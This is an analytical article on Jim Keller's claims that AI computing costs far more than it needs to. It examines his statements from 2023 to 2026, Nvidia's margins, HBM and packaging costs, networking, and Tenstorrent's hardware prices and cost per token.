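# Jim Keller on the cost of AI computing and the economics of AI chips

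## What Keller has claimed about the price of AI computing

Jim Keller is a chip designer and the chief executive of Tenstorrent, which designs processors and servers for artificial intelligence. Since at least 2023, he has argued that AI computing costs several times more than it needs to. Nvidia had over 80% of sales of AI processors in mid-2024, according to estimates Shilov cites in *Chip design legend Jim Keller aims for Tenstorrent wins in market*. Keller blames the high price on Nvidia's margins, its expensive memory and packaging, and its proprietary networking, and Tenstorrent builds products that avoid them.

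People in the industry listen to Keller because of what he has built. The Computer Architecture Podcast lists among his work Digital Equipment Corporation's Alpha processors, AMD's K7, K8 and Zen, Apple's A4 and A5, and Tesla's self-driving chip, along with a senior post at Intel. Keller was an early investor in Tenstorrent, which three engineers founded in Toronto in 2016. He became its chief technology officer in January 2021 and its chief executive in January 2023. He therefore sells the alternative he recommends, and several of his figures came out alongside a funding round or a product launch. His wording deserves close scrutiny for that reason, though his argument shouldn't be dismissed because of it.

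### Terms

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted to do the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are accelerators, and so is Tenstorrent's current chip, Blackhole. Training means developing a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge amounts of data. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. A developer pays for training up front, while inference costs grow with every user. Inference providers count output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually quote a price per million tokens.

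Accelerators spend much of their time moving data, so the choice of memory strongly affects their speed and price. SRAM is small, very fast memory on the processor chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor and is very fast and expensive. A silicon interposer, a slice of silicon inside the package, connects HBM to the processor. GDDR6 is ordinary graphics-card memory, cheaper and slower than HBM. Tenstorrent uses GDDR6, a choice it made before Keller joined. *Jim Keller Becomes CTO at Tenstorrent*, a report from January 2021, already described the company's next chip as having GDDR6 and a "mid-range cost structure".

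Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after the direct cost of making it, so the price is the cost divided by one minus the margin. A 50% margin means a price of twice the cost, a 75% margin four times, and an 80% margin five times, so at high margins a small change in margin changes the price a lot.

### The 2023 target

Keller gave his largest number in August 2023, in an interview that Prickett Morgan published as *Unleashing An Open Source Torrent On CPUs And AI Engines* on the day Tenstorrent announced new funding. Asked how much Tenstorrent's chips could lower the cost of AI training, Keller answered, "Our target is 5X to 10X cheaper."

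The interviewer supplied the baseline for Keller's fivefold saving: "than GPU systems of similar performance". Keller replied "Yeah" and moved on to the technical reasons. He named no date, model or chip. Tenstorrent was then selling chips made on an older 12-nanometre process, and its software effort had stalled after the first ten models and gone through two major rewrites. Keller called the saving a target, and nobody could have checked it against those products.

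In the same interview, Keller said venture capitalists had told him that when they raised $50 million for an AI software startup, $40 million of it would end up with Nvidia. A founder might expect to get the same performance from Tenstorrent for $10 million, he said, "but you have to do a lot more work". That is a fourfold saving, slightly below the target range, and it doesn't count the extra work. If that work took twenty engineers a year at $300,000 each, the total cost would rise to $16 million and the saving would fall to two and a half times. Keller granted that for a startup in a hurry, paying Nvidia was "a good answer".

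Keller also told Prickett Morgan that growing companies end up paying "3X or more" to run AI in the cloud compared with their own data centres, depending on what they buy and how long they spread the cost. This figure compares renting with owning. It applies to Nvidia's hardware as much as to Tenstorrent's, and multiplying it by the chip saving would be a mistake.

### Four remarks from 2024

In February 2024, newspapers reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a worldwide network of chip factories. Altman joked on X, "why not 8". Keller replied, "I can do it for less than $1 trillion," according to Tom's Hardware's *Legendary chip architect Jim Keller responds to Sam Altman's plan*. He would start by "eliminating the margin stacking", in which each firm in a supply chain adds its margin to a price that already includes the previous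 firm's. He said there were "two–three layers" of it. He would then make the chips much faster, which he called "harder but doable".

Neither side of the exchange specified how much computing the money would buy, so Keller's remark is hard to read as another claim of a five- to sevenfold saving. The Decoder's *The trillion-dollar question* pointed out that the reported figure came without a time horizon, and Keller was answering a joke about a rumour. Even Keller's own figure was nearly twice the semiconductor industry's $527 billion in sales the previous year.

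The April 2024 remark is harder to pin down. Nvidia had just announced Blackwell, its new generation of GPUs, with a reported development cost of $10 billion. On 11 April Keller posted an image on X arguing that Nvidia should have connected the chips with Ethernet, the common networking standard, instead of its proprietary NVLink. News sites paraphrased the image rather than quoting it, and their sums differ:

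- Law (2024), in *Jim Keller Says Using Ethernet Could've Saved NVIDIA US$9 Billion Developing Blackwell*, put the saving at $9 billion.
- Zuhair, in *Jim Keller Criticizes NVIDIA's Blackwell's $10 Billion R&D Cost*, had Keller saying that $1 billion would have been enough, which comes to the same thing.
- Fudzilla's *Nvidia wasted $9 billion on Blackwell* (2024) agreed on the sum, and added that a competitor of Nvidia's might have a motive.
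- Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller suggests Nvidia should have used Ethernet* reported only "billions", and allowed that Keller might be trolling.
- Tsai and Chen, in *Room for more than Nvidia*, wrote three months later that the saving was $1 billion.

The last figure looks like a slip that gives the amount Nvidia would still have spent instead of the amount it would have saved. The intended saving was most likely $9 billion.

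Whatever the exact sum, a company pays the development cost once and spreads it over every chip it sells. $9 billion comes to $9,000 per chip over one million chips, or $1,800 over five million. Zuhair's article gives the price of a chip as $30,000 to $40,000. A tenfold cut in development cost could therefore leave that price almost unchanged, and Nvidia would not have to pass the saving on.

The only direct comparison between named systems came in July 2024. After a Nikkei Asia interview with Keller, Tsai and Chen reported that Galaxy, Tenstorrent's server with 32 of its chips, was three times as efficient as Nvidia's DGX server and cost 33% less. They attributed the figures to the company, while Wccftech's *Jim Keller Says That Tenstorrent Is Going After AI Markets* attributed them to Keller personally. Shilov, writing about the same interview, reported the weaker claim that the efficiency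 of Tenstorrent's forthcoming processors was "comparable" to that of Nvidia's GPUs.

None of these accounts defines "efficiency", and the meaning of the claim depends largely on that definition. If it means work done per server, a Galaxy does three times the work of a DGX for two thirds of the money, or 4.5 times as much work per dollar. If it means work per dollar, the factor of three already includes the lower price, and a Galaxy does only twice the work of a DGX. If it means work per watt, as engineers often use the term, a given job takes two thirds less electricity, but the claim gives no information about speed. Tenstorrent would be close to its 2023 target under the first reading, but under the third only if the Galaxy were also much faster. The comparison also predates the Blackhole version of Galaxy that Tenstorrent sells now.

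In August 2024, Asia Economy's interview *'Semiconductor Legend' Jim Keller* carried the headline "HBM is Too Expensive", referring to high-bandwidth memory. This is about as close as Keller comes to saying outright that AI computing is too expensive, and it concerns one component. In December, as Tenstorrent announced about $700 million of new investment, Bloomberg's *Bezos backs AI chipmaker vying with Nvidia at $2.6 billion value* (2024) quoted him as saying "You can't beat Nvidia if you use HBM", because Nvidia buys the most of it and gets it more cheaply. Keller thus concedes that Nvidia is the low-cost producer of chips that use HBM. But he also said that Nvidia, having built HBM into its products, will "never be able to bring the price down".

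### The statements of 2026

At the launch of Tenstorrent's Blackhole Galaxy on 1 May 2026, Keller described the opposite approach, which puts four pieces of silicon in one large package with an interposer, and said, "That will never be cheap." *TT-Deploy*, the company's account of the event, also includes a price given not by Keller but by Jasmina Vasiljevic, who leads the AI software teams. Vasiljevic promised 500 tokens per second for each user, "still at $6 per million tokens". This service was on the roadmap but not yet available.

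The other figures also came from colleagues. Amr El-Ashmawi, a Tenstorrent vice-president, said in GamesBeat's *Tenstorrent enables AI at scale with Tenstorrent Galaxy Blackhole platform* that generating 1,000 images costs about $20 on GPUs and that Tenstorrent was "driving toward" $4. According to a headline on Mujtaba's launch report, *Tenstorrent Vows to 'Crush Everyone' as Galaxy Blackhole Hits 350 Tokens/s*, Tenstorrent undercuts Nvidia's GB300 fivefold on total cost of ownership, which is the cost of buying a machine plus the cost of running it.

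Keller gave his own figures in June, in an interview with Ward-Foxton (2026), *Jim Keller*. He said that some buyers had placed $100 million orders with Nvidia and faced a year's wait, so they had taken a $20 million Tenstorrent machine "because it's a lot cheaper". The gap between these sums is not evidence that the fivefold saving of 2023 has been achieved, because Keller did not say that the two machines could do the same work. The wait for Nvidia's hardware also gave buyers a reason to spend $20 million elsewhere, whatever the relative prices.

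His second case is closer to a fair comparison. One customer attached Galaxy servers to GPUs it already owned and doubled or tripled its token rate. Keller said "it would have been cheaper" if the customer had bought only Tenstorrent hardware from the start, but he did not say by how much. Ward-Foxton also reports his view that large Galaxy installations can run faster than the machines of Cerebras, another Nvidia rival, at a fraction of the hardware cost, but "fraction" appears in the reporter's paraphrase, without a number.

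These appear to be the latest figures Keller has given for the price gap. The main Tenstorrent news since then is that the company raised $1.5 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6.2 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B to expand its open compute*). Part of the money will go toward deploying Galaxy servers at scale, according to *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips* (Rojas, 2026).

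### Different claims about different costs

Keller's statements are of three kinds: targets Tenstorrent hopes to reach, comparisons between two products or budgets, and forecasts about what will or won't become cheap. The statements also measure different things.

| Date | Claim | Kind | Cost in question | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Training "5X to 10X cheaper" | Target | Training | 5 to 10 times |
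| Aug 2023 | $10 million in place of $40 million | Comparison | Hardware budget | 4 times, before extra work |
| Feb 2024 | Under $1 trillion in place of $5–7 trillion | Forecast | Worldwide chip supply | More than 5 to 7 times, for an unspecified output |
| Apr 2024 | Ethernet for Blackwell | Comparison | Development | About 10 times on the likeliest reading |
| Jul 2024 | Galaxy 33% cheaper than DGX | Comparison | System price | 1.5 times |
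| Dec 2024 | Nvidia can't bring the price down with HBM | Forecast | Chip price | None given |
| May 2026 | Large packages "will never be cheap" | Forecast | Chip price | None given |
| Jun 2026 | $20 million machine, $100 million order | Comparison | Size of order | Unknown, since the capacities may differ |

Keller's forecasts about chips mostly concern what Nvidia's way of building them will prevent. He doesn't predict when AI computing will become cheap or how far its price will fall. In 2023 he expected buyers to start looking for alternatives once the hype wore off. The more general prediction that the taste for expensive hardware will fade comes from Wei-han Lien, Tenstorrent's chief CPU architect, whom Tsai and Chen quote.

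The widest gap in the table is between the 33% and the "5X to 10X". Taking a third off a price makes something 1.5 times cheaper, while making it five to ten times cheaper means taking off 80% to 90%. The discount is also on the price of a server, whereas the target is for the cost of a job, which depends on how much work each server does as well as its price. A server at two thirds of its rival's price would need to do 3.3 times as much training as the rival to reach a fivefold saving in hardware cost, and 6.7 times as much to reach a tenfold one. If it did only half as much, the buyer would need two of them and would pay a third more.

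Hardware is also only part of the cost of a training run, which needs electricity, buildings and staff too. If hardware made up 60% of the total, cutting its cost tenfold would lower the total by 54%, assuming the other costs stayed the same.

The fairest single measure for inference is the cost per million tokens, which divides the cost of hardware, power and operation by output. Vasiljevic's $6 is a figure of this type. Both it and El-Ashmawi's $4 for images are for inference, but the target Keller set in 2023 was for training.

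## Why Keller thinks AI chips cost more than they need to

Keller's complaints about margins, about memory and packaging, and about networking concern different parts of the price. Better engineering would lower the cost of making a chip, and a lower margin would reduce the markup on that cost, so the savings multiply. Fixing only one of the three problems would not produce a tenfold saving.

### Margins

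Keller told Prickett Morgan that a company whose gross margin is much under 10% will struggle to make money, and that "if you go over 50 percent you are going to invite competition". Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Rivals have appeared, as Keller's rule predicts. The rule has no timeline for when they will force the price down, and they hadn't done so three years after he stated it.

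Suppose a chip costs $1,000 to make and sells for $4,000, a 75% margin. Cutting the margin to Keller's limit of 50% would halve the price to $2,000. Selling at cost would cut the price fourfold, but leave the seller with nothing to pay its engineers. Keller's target of a five- to tenfold saving means a price of $400 to $800. To earn a 50% margin at that price, a company has to make the chip for $200 to $400. Engineering would therefore have to cut the manufacturing cost by a factor of 2.5 to 5, which is more than the factor of 2 saved by lowering the margin.

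The margin on the chip alone is probably higher than the company's average. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts it at about 80% for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, based on reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put it above 85% for the earlier H100. At 80%, the price is five times the cost, and the unit cost would have to fall by a factor of only two to four to meet Keller's target. But most Blackwell chips reach customers inside servers and racks, and Epoch AI thinks their other components carry lower margins.

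Margin stacking makes the total markup larger than any one company's. For example, a memory maker might spend $1,000 on the memory for one accelerator and sell it at a 50% margin, for $2,000. The chip vendor adds $1,000 of other parts, which brings its cost to $3,000, and sells the accelerator at a 75% margin, for $12,000. A cloud company then rents it out at a 50% margin, so the customer pays $24,000 over the chip's life for $2,000 worth of manufacturing, ignoring electricity and buildings. If all three companies took a 30% margin instead, the customer would pay about $5,000.

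That is nearly a fivefold saving without any change in engineering, but a chip designer controls only one of the three margins. If only the chip vendor cuts its margin to 50%, the customer in this example still pays $12,000. Tenstorrent, like Nvidia, buys memory from outside suppliers, and customers who rent its machines also pay the cloud company's margin. Keller's other solution is to license Tenstorrent's designs to companies that want to build their own products. Such a company can avoid paying "60 percent or 80 percent gross margin to someone else", though it takes on the cost of developing a chip.

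Defenders of Nvidia's margin point out that it pays for things not counted in the cost of a chip, such as research, software and a guaranteed supply of parts. Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company's advantage is the systems, software and supply chain around the silicon, and "was never the silicon" itself.

Nvidia's accounts don't support the research and software part of this defence, at least at the company's present size. Its operating expenses, which include research, software development and sales staff, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, against a gross profit of about $87 billion. If Nvidia had sold the same products at a 50% margin, its gross profit would have been about $29 billion, still three times those expenses. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. A small rival has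 far fewer chips to spread its development costs over. A company with Nvidia's research budget and a twentieth of its sales would lose money even at a 75% margin.

Supply is a better justification for Nvidia's margin. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, Nvidia's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three years of its current spending on making products. Kerravala reports that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. If demand for AI chips collapsed, Nvidia would still have to meet those commitments, and some of its margin is payment for that risk. But if Keller is right that some buyers face a year's wait, the commitments don't fully assure buyers of supply.

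### Memory and packaging

A language model answers a request in two stages. During prefill it processes all the prompt's tokens together. During decode it produces the answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory again. A chip that reads 7 terabytes per second can read a model with 70 billion one-byte weights 100 times per second, so it can't give a single user more than 100 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic is. Producing those tokens takes roughly 14 trillion operations per second, which is less than 1% of the capacity of a chip that can perform 2,000 trillion.

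Operators get more out of the chip by raising the batch size, the number of requests it serves at once. With a batch of 32, reading the weights once produces 32 tokens. But each user also has a KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. The chip must read each cache separately, and a cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits inference when computing power does not. Nvidia pays for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ease that limit.

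HBM needs thousands of very fine connections to the processor, far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry, so the manufacturer joins the two inside one package. The B200 uses small silicon bridges for this instead of one large interposer. Epoch AI's estimate of what a B200 costs to make breaks down as follows:

| Part | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
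| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Good parts lost in faulty packages | About $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | About $500 | 8% |
| Total | About $6,400 | 100% |

These are estimates because Nvidia doesn't publish the figures. Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range and calculated the total many times with values drawn from those ranges. It priced HBM at $14 to $17 per gigabyte. For packaging, it estimated how much of the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips, came from Nvidia and divided that by the number of Blackwell chips shipped. The least certain item is the loss from faulty packages. The manufacturer can't recover the processor dies or memory from a package that fails its test, and Epoch AI assumed that 65% to 95% of packages pass. At 80%, the $3,800 of dies and memory in each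 working chip costs $4,750 once the failed packages are included. Estimates of this loss range from $420 to $1,700. The total excludes research, software and networking.

Keller said the H100's HBM was worth more than Nvidia's own silicon. Epoch AI's figures for the B200 put the HBM at three times the value of the silicon. Across AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The uncertainty ranges for those two shares overlap if every component's cost is allowed to reach its extreme, but not if only the cost of memory varies.

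In the table, HBM, packaging and the losses from faulty packages account for about $5,000 of the B200's $6,400 production cost, leaving $1,400 for everything else. At an 80% margin, the chip sells for $32,000. A chip five times cheaper would sell for $6,400 and, at a 50% margin, would have to cost $3,200 to make. If everything else still cost $1,400, that would leave $1,800 for another kind of memory and a simpler package, which is at least conceivable. A chip ten times cheaper would have to cost $1,600 to make, leaving $200. Lower margins and cheaper memory and packaging could therefore meet Keller's lower target, but his upper one would also need a cheaper or more productive processor. Both calculations assume that the new chip does as much work as the B200 with slower memory.

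Keller's solution is to move less data in and out of memory. A GPU often writes the result of one operation to memory so that the next operation can read it back. Tenstorrent's chip is a grid of small cores, each with its own SRAM. Its compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the hardware, spreads the model's operations across the grid so each core can send its result straight to the core that needs it next. SemiAnalysis' *Tenstorrent Wormhole Analysis*, published in 2021 about an earlier chip, explains that the data travels in small packets, each with a header giving its destination, and that a router in every core passes them along.

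This cuts the traffic in intermediate results. During decode, however, most of the traffic is weights and KV cache, and passing results between cores doesn't reduce it unless the weights are in SRAM too. Keller told Ward-Foxton that the weights will be in SRAM if there are enough chips. With fewer chips, the data streams in from DRAM (the family of memory that includes GDDR6 and HBM) with some loss of speed. A 100-gigabyte model would fill the SRAM of 500 chips with 200 megabytes each, leaving no room for the KV cache. The buyer saves on memory but spends more on processors, which makes sense only if those 500 chips produce enough tokens to pay for themselves.

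Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered this argument in January 2026, when analysts asked whether SRAM and cheaper memory could end Nvidia's dependence on HBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains why SRAM isn't here to eat HBM's lunch*, Huang agreed that SRAM could be "insanely fast" for some workloads, but said the models that fit in it were "like 100 times smaller". He also argued that AI model designs keep changing and that each new one strains a different part of the machine. Hardware built for 5% or 10% of a data centre's work sits idle when that work isn't there.

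Huang's point about size applies more to chips that have only SRAM than to Tenstorrent's, which can fall back on GDDR6. His point about changing workloads is harder for Keller to answer, because Tenstorrent's savings depend on a compiler finding a good layout for each new kind of model.

Nvidia has since moved partly towards SRAM. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes the Groq 3 LPU, a chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform that relies mainly on SRAM and has no HBM. It handles decode, and Ward-Foxton reports that each rack of these chips needs about three racks of Nvidia's other processors, one for prefill and two to hold the KV cache. Nvidia evidently accepts that HBM isn't the best memory for every stage of inference, but it still uses HBM for the rest. Keller says a Tenstorrent machine doesn't need this division, because the chips that do the decoding also hold the KV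 cache in their attached DRAM.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Tenstorrent avoids competing for HBM by using GDDR6, but this didn't protect the company from the shortage. AI chips used over 90% of the HBM produced in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and HBM prices spiked in early 2026. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM of every kind, so the shortage spread beyond HBM. In June, TweakTown's *AMD plans to increase the price of its graphics cards by 10-15%* attributed the expected rise to the cost of GDDR6, whose spot price it said had "ballooned" since late 2025. The report relied on unconfirmed information from sources in the Chinese graphics-card trade, and a graphics card's price is only indirect evidence of what its memory costs. The report suggests that GDDR6 has become more expensive, but it doesn't show whether the price gap between GDDR6 and HBM has narrowed.

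The effect on Nvidia is clearer. In August, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the companies that assemble Nvidia's servers had told large customers to expect price increases of more than 15% in many cases from early 2027. A few days later, Nvidia forecast that memory costs would cut its gross margin from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January (Financial News, 2026). Huang expected a gross margin of 72% to 73% for the following year, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026).

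The Next Web wrote that Nvidia was not absorbing the extra cost, while Moriarty wrote that it was. Both can be right. A product that sells for $100 and costs $25 to make has a 75% margin. If Nvidia raises the price by 15%, to $115, and its margin falls to 72.5%, the product now costs about $31.60 to make. Nvidia's percentage margin has shrunk, but the buyer pays $15 more when the cost has risen by only $6.60. This is an example of margin stacking, and it supports Keller's complaint.

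But a shortage also hurts a company that follows his advice on margins. If unit cost rises by 10% and the price stays the same, a seller with a 75% margin loses 2.5 percentage points of margin, and one with a 50% margin loses five. Nvidia can therefore get through a year of expensive memory more easily than a rival with lower margins can.

### Networking

Large models run on many chips that have to exchange data constantly. Nvidia connects the GPUs within a server or rack through NVLink and often connects servers through InfiniBand, another type of network. Both use switches, which forward data between chips or machines. Keller told Prickett Morgan that "Nvidia likes selling high margin InfiniBand switches", and asked why a couple of hundred chips needed an InfiniBand switch between them.

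Tenstorrent builds Ethernet ports into the chip and runs cables directly from chip to chip. The network that carries packets between cores continues through those ports, so each chip also acts as a switch. The Wormhole chip that SemiAnalysis described in 2021 had 16 ports of 100 gigabits per second each. At that time, connecting more than eight Nvidia GPUs required an Nvidia switch, and connecting more than 16 also required InfiniBand equipment.

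Neither Keller nor Epoch AI says how much this saves. If switches and network cards made up a fifth of the price of a cluster, removing all of them would cut the price by 20%, much less than halving the margin would.

Removing the switches also reduces performance. Data can cross a small switched network in two steps, from chip to switch and from switch to chip. In a mesh, where each chip connects only to its neighbours, a packet has to pass through every chip on the way. In a square grid of 256 chips, a trip between opposite corners takes 30 steps, and the average trip takes about 11. Each packet takes up capacity on every link it crosses, so a mesh works well when neighbouring chips exchange data but becomes congested when distant chips do. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of a much larger network, can produce a lot of long-distance traffic.

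The parts of the model that communicate most therefore have to be placed close together. Tenstorrent planned for the compiler to do this, so that the programmer would see only one large array of cores. SemiAnalysis thought this would be a remarkable advance if it worked, but doubted that the compiler could place and route everything without causing congestion. Tenstorrent has since run a large model across 512 chips, so the hardware can work at that scale. But that demonstration doesn't show how much hand-tuning the model needed, or how long the next one will take.

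Even with a perfect layout, chips have to spend time communicating. If one chip needs 100 milliseconds to compute a token, a hundred chips could share the computing and finish it in one millisecond. But if they spend another millisecond exchanging results, the token takes two, and the buyer has paid for 100 chips to get the speed of 50. Cheaper chips make this waste less expensive but don't eliminate it.

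Keller responds that his machines have enough connections to keep the exchange short. He told Ward-Foxton that competing designs often fail because a chip's computing area grows faster than the space along its edges for links to other chips. A Galaxy server has 56 Ethernet ports, while a GPU server might have eight external ones. This comparison omits port speed, which matters because eight fast ports can carry more data than 56 slow ones.

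### Dear machines and cheap tokens

The general case for paying Nvidia's prices is that customers want tokens, and an expensive machine can produce them more cheaply than an inexpensive one. SemiAnalysis attributed Nvidia's pricing power to its lead in performance and total cost of ownership. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) wrote in May that better hardware and software had sharply reduced the cost of generating tokens, and that Vera Rubin was another large improvement in performance per dollar. Nvidia's prices and margins stayed high as these costs fell.

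Suppose one system costs $4 million and produces 100,000 tokens per second, while another costs $1 million and produces 20,000. If both run at full load for four years, the hardware cost per million tokens is about 32 cents on the first system and 40 cents on the second. The cheaper system would have to produce 25,000 tokens per second to match the larger one. It could also be the better purchase for a buyer with too little work for the larger system, whose cost per million tokens rises to 63 cents at half load.

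## What Tenstorrent's chips cost and what they deliver

Tenstorrent publishes list prices for much of its hardware, so outsiders can check part of Keller's argument. *Introduction to Tenstorrent* (Vartanians, 2026) dates the company's first AI chip, Grayskull, to 2023 and its second, Wormhole, to 2024. Blackhole followed in 2025.

| | Grayskull | Wormhole | Blackhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 12 nm | 12 nm | 6 nm |
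| Cores per chip | Up to 120 | Up to 80 | 140 at launch, 120 on cards now |
| SRAM | 120 MB | 120 MB | 180 MB with 120 cores |
| Memory | 8 GB LPDDR4 | 12 GB GDDR6 | 32 GB GDDR6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 118 GB/s | 288 GB/s | 512 GB/s |
| Cheapest card at launch | $599 | $999 | $999 |
| Cheapest card in late 2026 | Discontinued | $999 or more | $999 |

The p100, Tenstorrent's $999 Blackhole card, has 28 gigabytes of memory and no network ports. Nomad76's *Tenstorrent Launches Blackhole Developer Products at Tenstorrent Dev Day* gave that price at launch, and Tenstorrent's *Cards* lists the current version at the same price.

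In January 2026 Tenstorrent cut the p150, the Blackhole card with network ports, from 140 cores to 120. New cards shipped with the lower number, and a firmware update switched off 20 cores in cards customers already owned. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's Tenstorrent is downgrading Blackhole p150 cards from 140 to 120*, the card's rated speed fell 14%, from 774 to 664 teraflops (trillions of operations per second), but Tenstorrent put the loss in typical work at 1–2%. The company gave no reason for the cut. Tom's Hardware wondered whether too many chips had faulty cores, which would be odd for such a mature manufacturing process. If the 1–2% is right, something other than arithmetic, such as memory or software, was already limiting the card's speed in typical work.

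### The price of a Galaxy

Tenstorrent (2026) put the Galaxy Blackhole server on general sale on 28 April at a starting price of $110,000. By late November, *Run Anything, Fast*, Tenstorrent's sales page for the product, listed it at $160,000, a rise of 45%. The price of a set of four rose from $440,000 to $640,000. Tenstorrent appears not to have publicly announced or explained the increase.

The memory shortage probably explains part of the increase, but it would have to be very severe to explain all of it. A Galaxy holds a terabyte of GDDR6 and up to 576 gigabytes of ordinary server memory. For memory alone to account for the extra $50,000, each gigabyte would have to cost about $32 more, roughly twice what Epoch AI estimated Nvidia pays for a gigabyte of HBM. If Tenstorrent charged customers double the extra cost to keep a 50% margin, each gigabyte would still have to cost about $16 more.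 Strong demand may account for the rest.

The Galaxy server also costs far more per chip than the cards do. Its price of $160,000 for 32 Blackhole chips works out to $5,000 each, while the p150 card cost $1,399 in January. The difference is about $115,000 per server, which has to cover the host processor, its memory, the chassis, the power supplies, assembly and Tenstorrent's profit. Tenstorrent may also be selling the cards cheaply to attract developers.

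Prices for Nvidia servers vary by manufacturer and customer, so the table below uses the price of eight B200 GPUs at $35,000 each, the middle of the range Epoch AI used, and leaves out the rest of the server. Eight B200s have about 36 petaflops (thousands of teraflops) of 8-bit arithmetic and 1.54 terabytes of memory. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) gives their combined memory bandwidth as 64 terabytes per second. A Galaxy has 23 petaflops, one terabyte of memory and 16 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

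| | Galaxy at $110,000 | Galaxy at $160,000 | Eight B200s at $280,000 | Nvidia server price that would match the $160,000 Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per petaflop | $4,800 | $7,000 | $7,800 | $250,000 |
| Per terabyte of memory | $110,000 | $160,000 | $182,000 | $246,000 |
| Per TB/s of memory bandwidth | $6,900 | $10,000 | $4,400 | $640,000 |

The Galaxy is cheaper for arithmetic and memory capacity, and the gap widens once the rest of Nvidia's server is included. If the complete server cost $500,000, its arithmetic would cost twice as much as the Galaxy's. But the Galaxy is more expensive for memory bandwidth unless the Nvidia server costs over $640,000. This is a problem for Keller because decode depends heavily on bandwidth. At the January card price, a Blackhole's bandwidth cost about $2,700 per terabyte per second, well below the B200's. So bandwidth can be cheaper with GDDR6,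 but the Galaxy's list price more than cancels that advantage.

The Galaxy also has 6.2 gigabytes of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 2,900 terabytes per second, about 180 times that of its GDDR6. Whether this makes up for the slow memory depends on how much of a model's work can stay in SRAM.

### The DeepSeek demonstration

Tenstorrent's main evidence is a demonstration at its launch event on 1 May 2026, where it ran DeepSeek R1, an openly available language model with 671 billion parameters, on 16 Galaxies (512 chips in total). Tenstorrent reported more than 350 tokens per second per user at a batch size of 32, with a four-second wait for the first token. Futurum Group's *Tenstorrent's Galaxy Blackhole*, an analyst's account of the launch, gives a lower figure of 308 and lists the 350 version as "coming soon". Tenstorrent itself described that version as "shipping in two weeks", so customers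 probably couldn't use it on the day of the launch. In July Tenstorrent (2026) raised its figure to more than 400.

If 32 users each receive 350 tokens per second, the 16 servers produce 11,200 tokens per second, or about 1.4 trillion over four years of continuous work. The servers cost $1.76 million at the April price, or about $1.25 per million tokens, and $2.56 million at the November price, or $1.81 per million tokens.

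Few services are busy day and night. If the servers averaged 30% of capacity, the hardware cost per million tokens would be $4.15 at the old price and about $6 at the new one.

These sums leave out electricity, buildings, staff, repairs, interest and the operator's profit. Tenstorrent lists a Galaxy's average power use as 8 to 10 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add 32 to 40 cents per million tokens at full load, not counting cooling. The larger omission is prefill, the time the servers spend reading prompts, because the calculation assumes they spend all their time producing answers. If prefill took half their time, the hardware cost of each output token would double.

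An outside test of the older Wormhole chip suggests how much prompt and answer length can affect cost. *Tenstorrent Wormhole (32x)* (2026) covers a 32-chip machine running Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. With 32 simultaneous requests, short prompts and 512-token answers, the machine produced 1,091 output tokens per second. With 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers, it produced 304. At the current $70,000 price of a Wormhole Galaxy, the hardware at full use would cost about 51 cents per million output tokens in the first case and $1.82 in the second.

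Tenstorrent promises $6 per million tokens for the planned version, at 500 tokens per second per user. Futurum Group describes the $6 as the total cost of ownership per million output tokens. Tenstorrent didn't give the batch size, utilisation or electricity price behind the figure. If 16 Galaxies reached that speed with 32 users, hardware at the November price would cost $1.27 per million tokens at full utilisation and $4.23 at 30%. An operator charging $6 could then plausibly cover its costs, if prefill didn't take up too much of the servers' time.

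### How the cost compares with GPUs

According to Mujtaba, Tenstorrent compared its $6 with about $30 on Nvidia's GB300. The best independent check on the Nvidia figure is InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' benchmark of many kinds of accelerators. The costs in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* include owning and operating the machines, but they are per million tokens of prompt and output combined. The test uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, so multiplying by nine gives the cost per million output tokens.

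| Tokens per second per user | GB300, per million tokens of all kinds | GB300, per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | $0.052 | $0.47 |
| 167 | $0.14 | $1.26 |
| 240 | $0.67 | About $6 |

Nvidia would be cheaper for a customer content with 167 tokens per second. The GB300's $1.26 includes prefill and running costs, which the Galaxy's $1.81 leaves out. Tenstorrent could lower its cost by serving more users more slowly, but it hasn't published a figure for that.

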